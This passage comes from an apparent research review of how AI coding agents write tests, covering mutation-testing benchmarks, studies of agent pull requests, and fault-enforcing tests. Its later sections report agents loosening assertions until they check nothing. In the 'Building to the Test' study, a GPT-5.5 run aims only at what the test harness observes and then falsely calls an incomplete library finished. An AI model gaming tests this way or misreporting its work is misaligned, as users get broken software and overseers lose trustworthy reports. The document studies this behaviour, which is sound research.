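4. Agents wrote trial programs and tests from the specification. When something failed because the specification was vague or wrong, an agent corrected it. This went on until the specification was to blame for fewer than 5% of the failing tests.

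To grade a suite, a program first runs it on the original, correct software. Tests that pass are valid, and only valid tests count towards the mutation score, because a test that fails on everything would otherwise be credited with detecting every mutant. Egashira and colleagues also had the same models write the software from the same specifications, and ran the reference tests on the result.

| Model | Mutants detected | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the model's own software | Cost per suite |
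|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The software that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote passed about 92% of the reference tests, so the models evidently interpreted most of the specifications' requirements correctly, but their test suites missed about half of the mutants. A high share of valid tests is weak evidence that a suite is strong, because even a test that only checks whether a program prints its version number is valid. The benchmark has no results yet for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

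### One path or two

One of the programs is ast-grep, which searches source code for patterns. According to the specification, its `run` command must accept several file paths. One mutant ignores the second path. In simplified form, a test could use either of these commands:

```
ast-grep run -p PATTERN a.js
ast-grep run -p PATTERN a.js b.js
```

GPT-5.6 Sol's suite tested the command only with a single path, so it missed a mutant that ignores additional paths. With one path, the mutant prints the same matches as the original. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files, which caught the mutant because the matches from `b.js` were missing.

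Egashira and colleagues often found this pattern, in which the suites test each main feature but leave out combinations of inputs and unusual cases. Another mutant of ast-grep fails to find `await` expressions in JavaScript when the user names no path, which should make the program search the current folder. A test must combine all three conditions to detect it. Opus tested `await` only in Python and always named a file, while Sol never tested `await`. The number of such combinations grows quickly as options are added. A program with 20 on/off options has 190 pairs of options and even more groups of three.

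Other mutants survive because of weak assertions. Ast-grep can generate a script that helps users complete commands in their shell. One mutant returns the Zsh script when the user asks for the Elvish one. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the commands, so the Zsh script passed.

### What explains the low scores

Suite size is part of the explanation. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and Opus about 9% fewer. Across the models, larger suites tended to detect more mutants. But Opus, with nearly as many tests as the reference suites, still missed 44.5% of the mutants, so its tests must often have duplicated each other or checked the wrong things. Scores also fell as specifications grew longer, more clearly for Sol (correlation −0.42) than for Opus (−0.16).

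Uncertainty about the correct outputs explains very little of the low mutation score, at least for Sol. When Egashira and colleagues gave Sol the working program to run, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could use the program to find the correct output for any input, but it still had to choose which inputs to test.

Sol's mutation score rose with more reasoning, from 31.3% at the low setting ($0.45 per suite) to 46.5% at the highest setting tested ($2.40 per suite). Only Sol was tested at different settings, so the other models might also score higher with more reasoning.

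Some agents checked their tests against software they had written themselves. Without being told to, Opus wrote a trial version of the program in 149 of the 165 tasks and made its own mutants in 33. This may have contributed to its lead. However, Sol wrote trial programs in only four tasks and made no mutants, yet it still beat DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did both more often.

Combining several models' test suites adds little. Opus's suite alone detected 6,584 of the 12,130 mutants. Adding Sol's and Gemini's suites raised the total to 7,134, which left 41% undetected.

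The reference suites detect every mutant, but only because the researchers built the mutants from those tests. Egashira and colleagues did not measure how many mutants a human tester would detect with only the specification. The mutants are also unusually hard to find, because 73% of them fail exactly one reference test, typically out of hundreds. Many real faults affect more inputs, so a suite that detects half of these mutants may well detect more than half of ordinary faults.

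The benchmark is easier than most real projects in one respect, because few projects have specifications as detailed as the ones it provides. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, the test suites Sol wrote from the benchmark's specifications detected 25.5% of the mutants, while those it wrote from the official documentation alone detected 4.0%.

### Tests for code the agent can read

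Agents do better when they can read the code they are testing. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. They renamed parts of the code so that the models could not simply recall the original tests. The mutants in this study were generic code changes, not violations of a chosen requirement.

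| Author of the tests | Mutants detected | Lines executed | Lines covered per test | Tests that pass even without working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 81.8% | 92.6% | 2.2 | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 77.6% | 91.3% | 3.7 | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.4% | 87.3% | 11.6 | 8.1% |
| Human developers | 62.5% | 76.2% | 8.5 | 10.7% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the body of every function with code that does nothing useful. A test that still passes after this change does not check what the function does. About one in ten tests still passed, whether humans or agents had written them.

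The agents' lead comes largely from writing more tests, especially in Claude Code's case, and it shrinks as projects grow. In projects of up to 1,000 lines, Codex's tests detected 83.7% of the mutants, while the human tests detected 67.4%. In projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, they detected about the same share. The projects were all small by commercial standards, and Pasternak and colleagues expect that companies' test suites are often more mature than the human tests compared here.

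The 81.8% for Opus 5 here and the 55.5% in TestSuiteBench are hard to compare. An agent that can read the source code can see which branches exist and therefore which inputs to try, and generic mutants are easier to detect than mutants selected because very few tests detect them. An agent that can run the code can also copy its expected results from the output, even where the output is wrong.

Pasternak and colleagues also read the records of 675 Codex runs. In 55.7% of them, the agent never measured coverage, so passing tests did not show which code remained untested. In 15.3%, it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it could have tested. In 11.1%, the finished suite contained a poor oracle, such as an assertion that the agent had loosened until it no longer checked the intended property.

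### How often agents submit tests

The agents in these experiments were asked to write tests, but in ordinary work an agent may submit none. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, examined about 33,600 pull requests by five agents in AIDev, a public dataset. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. For Codex, which supplied most of the pull requests, the share rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while for Devin it stayed at about a third for most of the period. Depending on the agent, 30% to 58% of pull requests for new features included tests, compared with 1% to 13% of those for documentation changes.

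The tests in an agent's pull request do not necessarily run its new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined Java and Python pull requests from the same dataset. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests. For merged pull requests that contained both code and tests, the researchers ran the projects' suites with and without the agents' test changes. The agents' tests increased the share of new lines executed in 23 of 64 Java pull requests and 136 of 605 Python ones.

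In Java, the existing tests often covered all the new lines already, so the agents' tests could not increase coverage. This was rare in Python, where most pull requests that did not improve coverage did add tests, but those tests ran other code. In both languages, tests missed a larger share of new lines in error-handling code than in any other kind of code, at 86% in Java and 81% in Python.

Human developers also leave out tests, so these figures need a comparison. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests with agent involvement and 95,759 with no visible sign of it, from 391 Java repositories. Overall, 60.1% of the pull requests with agents changed tests, as did 59.4% of the others. But developers used agents more in projects that test less. Within a typical repository, and for changes of the same size, the figures were 55.0% with agents and 45.8% for the others.

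The agents added new tests more often than human developers did, but were less likely to modify or delete old ones. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests executed 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for human tests. This coverage comparison is shaky because only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups.

### Do the submitted tests check anything?

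A test that runs the right code still needs an oracle. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, sorted 86,156 changes to test files by the assertions they add. The changes come from the AIDev pull requests that Haque and colleagues studied. The scale has eight levels, shown here with examples from the online shop:

| Strength | What the added lines check | Example |
|---|---|---|
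| Weak | nothing | call `tax_cents(199)` and ignore the answer |
| Weak | a value exists | `assert tax_cents(199) is not None` |
| Weak | a condition is true, with no value compared | `assert is_taxable(book)` |
| Weak | the program called a stand-in for another component | checkout called the fake payment service |
| Weak | the output matches a saved copy | the receipt is the same as last time |
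| Strong | a specific value | `assert tax_cents(199) == 40` |
| Strong | an error, a type or the presence of an item | a negative price raises an error |
| Strong | two or more kinds of strong check | the tax is 40, and a negative price raises an error |

By this scale, 80.2% of the changes were weak, 11.3% compared a specific value, and 5.7% had several kinds of strong check. Strong oracles were more common in bug fixes (25.6%) and testing tasks (24.9%) than in new features (18.2%).

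Banik and colleagues classified only the added lines, so the 80.2% does not mean that four out of five tests check nothing. If an agent renames a function in a test file with many good assertions, the change counts as weak because it adds no assertion. Newly created files avoid this problem, since every line is new. Among these, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The sorting program searched for typical patterns in the text and agreed with human labels in 86.7% of a sample, so it may also have missed some assertions.

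Milanese and colleagues examined complete new test methods in Java and found a much more favourable result. Only 6.4% of the test methods in pull requests involving agents had no oracle, compared with 10.6% in other pull requests. Part of the difference may be because human developers more often put their assertions in shared helper functions, and the researchers did not count those assertions.

Most of the gap between 80.2% and 6.4% probably comes from the studies' different definitions. Milanese and colleagues count any assertion as an oracle, even one that only checks that a value exists, and they leave out changes to old tests. Their data also cover merged pull requests up to April 2026, while Banik and colleagues' data end in July 2025. Agents may have improved in between, but the studies differ too much to show it. Current evidence suggests that most new tests from agents contain some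 check, but it is much less certain how often that check would catch a wrong result.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents also write test files that they use only while working on a task. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied these files in runs by six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All the models worked with only a command line. Their instructions recommended testing unusual cases but left the details to the model.

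| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with a new test file | Assertions written | Print statements that show a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 2,159 | 8,462 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 466 | 1,382 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | (too few files) | (too few files) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 1,527 | 9,758 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 3,115 | 16,885 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 1,529 | 7,709 |

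GPT-5.2 hardly ever created a test file but solved almost as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. It may have tested its code in other ways, since the count of new test files leaves out runs of the project's existing tests and short checks typed on the command line.

The five other models wrote about five print statements for every assertion. The difference is easy to see with the faulty tax function:

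```python
print(tax_cents(199))          # shows 39, and the test passes
assert tax_cents(199) == 40    # the test fails
```

A test that prints 39 is useful to an agent that reads the output and knows the answer should be 40. It can also show an agent that does not yet know what to expect what the program does. More than half of the assertions the models wrote required an exact value.

To see whether these files affect success, Chen and colleagues reran four of the models with different instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any.

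| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which it changed its behaviour as told | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

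None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, which could be normal variation between runs. But the savings for Kimi and DeepSeek are large and clear.

The files may still be useful, since the results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent program. Still, the results agree with an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which agents solved almost as many SWE-bench tasks when they could not run code. The models in both experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of their own tests.

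SWE-bench also gives no credit for the tests that an agent leaves behind. Its success rate shows whether a test helped the agent during the task, but not whether the test would catch someone else's mistake a year later. TestSuiteBench comes closer to measuring that, and a model can do well on one benchmark and poorly on the other.

A test file of print statements may help the agent during the task but be worthless afterwards. If the agent leaves it in the pull request, CI will run it on every later change, and it will pass unless the code crashes. Some of the test files without assertions that Banik and colleagues counted may have begun this way, though they did not check. An agent could often turn such a file into a regression test by replacing each print statement with an assertion based on the requirements.

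## Can an agent's tests lock in its mistakes?

An agent that misunderstands a requirement can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Suppose a shop takes 10 euros off every order of at least 100 euros, and an agent reads "at least" as "more than":

```python
def price_cents(total_cents):
    if total_cents > 10000:
        return total_cents - 1000
    return total_cents
```

The agent then needs an expected value for an order of exactly 100 euros. It runs the function and copies the answer into a test:

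```python
def test_order_of_exactly_100_euros():
    assert price_cents(10000) == 10000
```

The test passes, and the pull request looks well tested. Months later a customer complains, and a developer changes `>` to `>=`. The function now correctly returns 9,000, but the test fails with `assert 9000 == 10000`, so the fix looks like a regression. The developer has to find out which number is right, and may undo the fix.

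Such a test can also discourage anyone from attempting a repair. Claude Opus 5 left the sidebar bug in Focalboard alone because the project's unit tests expected no sidebar update.

### Four classes of test

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call a test like this fault-enforcing. They run each test on the faulty code and on the fixed code, which gives four classes:

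| Class | Faulty code | Fixed code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | `price_cents(10000) == 9000` |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | `price_cents(10000) == 10000` |
| Weak | passes | passes | `price_cents(20000) == 19000` |
| Invalid | fails | fails | `price_cents(20000) == 18000` (takes off 10% instead of 10 euros) |

The weak test in the table misses only this fault, and would still catch a discount of the wrong size. Other tests would miss almost any fault. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for the mail import of Paperless-ngx, a document archive. The test used two messages that the program had already seen, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in place. All three assertions still hold if someone replaces the whole function with `return 0`.

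Sorting tests into these classes requires the fixed code, which doesn't exist yet when the agent writes its tests. The agent sees only whether a test passes. While the fault remains, every passing test is either weak or fault-enforcing. An agent that rewrites or deletes failing tests until everything passes therefore removes every test that could have revealed the fault.

### Do models follow the code or the requirement?

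Older test generators such as EvoSuite take their expected values from what the program does. Language models can also use names, comments and documentation, so they might infer what the program should do.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, used code from 24 Java projects to test whether faulty code leads models to reject correct assertions. They showed models a correct assertion with either the correct code or a version with a planted fault, and asked whether the assertion was right. The right answer was always yes. GPT-4o mini accepted 60% of the assertions when it saw the correct code and 47% when it saw the faulty code. GPT-5 mini, added in a later revision of the paper, accepted 92% and 65%. The newer model did better overall, but it was still more likely to reject a correct assertion when the code was faulty.

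Warning GPT-4o mini that the code might contain bugs did not change this pattern. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0`.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026) measured the effect within a coding session. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, wrote tests for Python tasks on which they had already produced faulty code. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone.

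When the models were given both the description and the code, their tests detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap either. Tests written from the description alone did not execute more code, and they often triggered fewer faults, so their advantage probably lies in better expected values. Hamidi and colleagues saw a similar gain when they hid the faulty code from the model.

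These detection rates are a poor guide to current agents, because the models were mostly small and the researchers kept only the hardest fault for each task. The comparison is still informative, because pressure to make the tests pass cannot explain the drop from 25% to 14%. The models had to repair only tests that didn't compile, not tests that failed.

Hiding the code does not help if the agent misreads the requirement. *FeatureArc* tested ten agents with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and its results suggest that such misreadings are common. An agent's code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 52.7% of cases when the last test the agent ran in a stage had passed, and in 45.2% when that test had failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 68.6% and 68.1%.

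In 239 of the stages that failed the hidden tests, the agent had checked every requirement, its own tests had passed, and no failed stage came immediately before. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54% of these failures, and missed cases for another 24%. In 34 of 60 sampled cases, the specification explicitly stated the expectation that was violated. The researchers did not run the agents' tests on correct code, so some of those tests may have simply missed the faults rather than enforced them.

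### Generated tests in three Python projects

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests enforce faults in large projects. They used 145 merged pull requests: 50 from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, 50 from Qiskit, a toolkit for quantum computing, and 45 from the data-analysis library pandas. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A program planted small faults in and around the functions that each pull request had changed, which produced 60,780 faulty versions.
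2. The researchers discarded every version that made one of the project's own tests fail.
3. They kept a remaining version only if a model could write, within eight attempts, a test that failed on it and passed on the correct code.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass and execute those lines. It never saw the correct code.

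| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test required that error in order to pass. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required an error of some kind, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones.

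There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones, but the study's design explains part of this gap. The model had to keep revising a test until it passed on the faulty code, so fault-revealing tests remained only if they still failed when it ran out of turns. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests, whereas ordinary test generators would discard them. If a project accepted only passing tests, 11% of the accepted tests in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas would be fault-enforcing, and none would reveal the fault.

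The experiment used only faults that the project's existing tests had missed. Those tests had caught 59% of the testable faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. The 8% to 17% range therefore applies to code with a fault that existing tests miss. The share should be lower across all the tests that agents write, because correct code contains no fault for a test to enforce.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to stronger agents. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and it was not given a separate description of what the pull request should do. An agent that has the original request can take expected values from it. However, many planted faults were cruder than real mistakes, which probably made them easier to notice.

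### How long the tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 pairs, each consisting of a fault and its fault-enforcing test, through up to 49 later pull requests. The typical pair stayed in the simulation for four to nine months, depending on the project. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to expose their faults, because changes elsewhere made the faulty code crash.

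These figures show that ordinary development rarely corrects a fault-enforcing test by accident. They do not show how long a real bug would survive, because the researchers put the fault back into the code at every step. A user might report a real bug within a week. The projects' own tests, including ones developers added later, failed at some point on 36% of the SciPy faults, but on only 6% of those in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

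In another simulation, the researchers let faults accumulate, adding at most one per pull request along with its fault-enforcing test, until some versions contained more than 20. The projects' own tests caught 14% of these faults in Qiskit, 21% in pandas and 30% in SciPy. These are minimums, because other faults made a test fail only when all the faults were present, and the researchers could not tell which one was responsible. Counting those would raise the shares to 34%, 41% and 57%. The low rates are unsurprising, because the researchers had kept only faults that the projects' tests missed at the start.

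### Tests that fall behind the code

A test that was correct when written can also become misleading. If the required behaviour changes and the test still passes, it may no longer check what the program should do. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a test stale.

One of their examples comes from jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. Its developers changed the rules for when the library puts an element on a new line. The test `unwrap` removed all line breaks before it compared the output, so it passed before and after the change. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted text. When Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode worked on the same change, they all repaired the three tests that failed, but none updated `unwrap`.

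This is one of 314 tasks from ten Java projects in the benchmark TEBench. The agent receives the changed program with the old tests and must find the tests that need updating and the places that need new ones. Shang and colleagues score the result with F1, which is high only if an agent finds most of the tests that the developers changed and edits few others. The average F1 across seven combinations of agent program and model was 60% for tests that failed, 53% for missing tests and 36% for stale tests. The agents typically ran the tests, fixed the failures and stopped, a routine that does not reveal stale tests.

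The score for stale tests may be too harsh, because developers sometimes edit a passing test just to tidy it up. The benchmark in *TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) therefore excludes such edits. It has 509 tasks in which a code change makes existing tests fail and 746 that call for new tests. The best agents, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 74.6% of the updates and 77.5% of the new tests.

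In the benchmark, a new test counts as a success only if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. Between 17% and 20% of the agents' new tests passed on both, so they did not detect the change. An updated test only has to pass on the new code, which is assumed to be correct.

That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark built from developers' accepted changes, but risky when an agent has just written the code itself. In one task, a change added a date and time to a trading bot's status text, and the old test failed because it expected the text without them. Updating the expected text was correct, but an agent would make the same edit if the date and time had been added by mistake. The failing test shows that the code and the expected text disagree, but finding out which is wrong requires checking them against the requirement.

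### When recording current behaviour is useful

Copying expected values from the program makes sense when there is good reason to trust it. The main case is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Suppose a shop has checked its tax calculation against its accountant's figures for years and now wants an agent to split the code into smaller functions. The agent can record the tax on 10,000 past sales, reorganise the code and recalculate it. Any difference points to a regression, and nobody has to work out 10,000 answers by hand.

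Such tests can be effective. In the experiment by Just and colleagues, the tests that EvoSuite recorded from corrected programs exposed about half of the real faults. Language models can also write such tests. In the 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues compared the models' assertions with EvoSuite's, using the same test inputs and code they assumed was correct. The models' assertions had a slightly higher mutation score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers concluded that models are better suited to regression testing than to finding faults already in the code, unless the tests have meaningful names.

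Recording a program's behaviour in tests can help even when some of that behaviour is wrong. Suppose an agent records the faulty discount function's results for orders of 50, 100 and 200 euros before refactoring it. Each test will fail if the refactoring changes its price. Only the 100-euro test will fail when someone corrects the threshold. If the agent notes in that test's name or a comment that 10,000 is only what the program returned at the time, a developer who sees it fail will know to check the shop's discount rule before undoing the fix.

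## What happens when passing the tests becomes the goal?

Even correct tests can mislead once an agent works mainly to pass them, because a test suite checks only some of the requirements and a change that passes may not meet the others.

Suppose the tests for the tax function, which rounds down instead of to the nearest cent, expect 40 for both 199 and 200 cents. The test with 199 fails. An agent that looks only at this failure might make the function round up:

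```python
def tax_cents(net_cents):
    return (net_cents * 20 + 99) // 100
```

Both tests now pass, but the tax on 201 cents is 40.2 cents, and the function returns 41 instead of 40. The share of passing tests rose from 50% to 100%. If all final digits are equally common, though, the new function is correct for 60% of prices, the same as the old one.

An agent can also shift its effort to the tested part of a task. Say a task has 100 requirements and tests for 20 of them. An agent that works from the description meets 80 requirements, including 16 of the 20 with tests, so its 80% pass rate is a fair estimate of the whole. An agent that works through the failing tests might meet all 20 tested requirements but have time for only 56 of the other 80. Its pass rate is 100%, but it has met only 76 requirements. Each test still checks its requirement correctly, but the tested requirements are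 no longer typical of the rest.

### Repair tools that deleted code

Researchers ran into this problem before language models could write useful patches. Early automated program repair tools took a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. They tried many small edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and accepted an edit if every test passed.

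The best-known tool, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined its patches and those of two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. Many did not even produce the right output for the test inputs. Some test scripts checked only whether the program had ended without reporting an error, so a wrong output counted as a pass. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts and then checked whether the remaining patches removed the defect:

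| Tool | Defects reportedly fixed | Defects with a patch that passes the corrected tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new) | 27 | 3 |

GenProg had produced 110 patches that passed the corrected tests, often several for one defect. Of these, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Deleting code can stop a failure, and the other tests still pass if none of them checks the deleted feature. Some patches removed security checks and created new vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues built the fourth tool, Kali, to only remove functionality, and it did at least as well as the other three.

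When given stronger tests that rejected all of its wrong patches, GenProg found no new patches. The edits it could make may not have included a correct fix, or its search may have been too inefficient to find one. Most defects had only one failing test, so the tool had no partial progress to guide it.

Long and Rinard, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two later tools and found that the possible edits for a defect typically included at most one correct patch and orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed every test. If there are 100 passing but wrong patches for each correct one, a tool that picks a passing patch at random will be right about 1% of the time. To do better, it needs other information, such as what human fixes usually look like.

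*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, also from 2015, used held-out tests to measure the problem. The researchers collected 998 faulty student versions of six small C programs from an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a model solution. They ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) with the instructor's tests, then judged the resulting patches with the other suite.

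The median patch from either tool passed all the tests used to produce it but only 75% of the held-out tests. Researchers call this overfitting, a machine learning term for a result that fits the examples used to produce it better than it fits new ones. Suites with higher coverage led to less overfitting. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

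The students' own fixes overfitted too, and neither tool did significantly better. The students could submit their work as often as they liked, and learned only how many of the instructor's tests had passed.

### Do language models overfit?

Language models write much better patches, but they overfit too. In the experiment on 449 SWE-bench tasks described earlier, revising patches against generated tests added more wrong patches that passed those tests than correct ones. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) reports the full experiment and also describes a version that hid the test from the model during revision. The model was told only that its patch had not yet made the test pass.

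Hiding the test did not reliably help. Among the patches that passed only after revision, the share that failed the benchmark's tests fell from 68% to 57% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but rose from 59% to 69% for GPT-4o. Each percentage is based on 14 to 22 patches, so the differences could be due to chance.

Better tests seem to matter more. Ahmed and Shinnar gave the models the fail-to-pass tests from the human fix and hid the regression tests. Of Claude's patches that passed the visible tests, 5.8% failed a hidden test, compared with 11.3% for GPT-4o. These figures look better partly because the visible tests also made up half of the grading standard.

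Low test coverage gave some warning of overfitting. The generated test executed every changed line in Claude's median correct patch, but less than 80% of the changed lines in the median overfitted patch.

### A library that nothing used

Three Microsoft researchers, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, showed in *Building to the Test* (June 2026) that an agent can pass nearly every test without delivering what the user asked for. They had two agents rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original uses React, and the agents had to reproduce it in Angular, another web framework, as a library of components that other programs can import. Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

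The original code served as the specification, so the intended behaviour was clear. The task description asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

The researchers had 222 tests that each operate a table in a browser and check one behaviour. One test clicks a column header twice and checks that the rows are in descending order. The original passes all 222. A library displays nothing until a program uses it, so the tests need a demo application that shows the table.

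Each agent made three attempts under each of three sets of instructions. Under the first set, it had no access to the tests. Under the second, it could run them but was told to treat them as a development aid and not as the goal. Under the third, that warning and some other guidance were removed, and the agent was told to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required. When it could run the tests, the agent saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code.

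| Agent | Access to tests | Tests passed in the three runs | Runs in which the demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 165, 177, 189 | (no demo) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 148, 166, 173 | (no demo) |
| GPT-5.5 | with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 |
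| GPT-5.5 | without the warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. In the other 11 runs with access, the agents ran the tests and passed 221 or 222 of them. In seven of these 11, the demo contained its own code for some of the tested behaviour. This is as if a shop asked an agent for a tax function that all its programs could call, but the agent wrote the calculation into a single invoice page, and the tests opened only that page.

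Ma and colleagues looked for library code that the demo never called. They checked four features in each of the 11 runs, or 44 cases: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. In 12 cases, the library had working code for the feature but the demo never called it. In another eight, the library had no working code for the feature. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

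To confirm that library code was unused, the researchers disabled it:

1. They replaced the library function that does the work, such as setting a column's width, with one that does nothing.
2. They reran the tests for that feature on the agent's demo.
3. If the tests still passed, the demo was not using the library's code.

A Claude run and a GPT-5.5 run had both passed all 29 resizing tests. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, the Claude run failed 12 of those tests, while the GPT-5.5 run still passed them all. Disabling library code changed no test results in the 12 cases where the demo didn't use it. Tests did fail in the three cases the researchers tried where the demo used the library.

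In four of its six runs with access to the tests, Claude delivered a library that its demo used. In the other two, where the instructions lacked the warning, it bypassed the library. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. The tests didn't check whether Claude wrote unit tests of its own or the file needed to publish the library. Claude always wrote both when it had no access to the tests, but wrote neither in any of the six runs with access.

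Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries but missed 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours, because their own unit tests did not cover interactive use. In one run, Claude considered trying the table in a browser but decided that its unit tests were enough. Access to the tests did improve the visible behaviour, and four runs achieved both a perfect score and a working library.

Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating. The tests were correct, the agents could neither read nor change them, and a correct library would have passed them all. The agents built the tested behaviour, but in the wrong place. Some of the agents' statements are harder to excuse. One GPT-5.5 run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", then announced that the library was complete, although it lacked selection, sorting and resizing. The researchers leave open whether such agents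 knew they were falling short, but in either case the user gets a library that doesn't do what the final message claims.

The study covers one task, two agents and 18 runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The set-up also made it easy to bypass the library, since the tests reached the library only through a demo that the agent had written. In the runs without access, the researchers wrote each library's demo themselves and made it call the library's code, so those runs could not fail in the same way. One library from those runs had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the audit did not count this as a problem.

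### How often do agents cheat?

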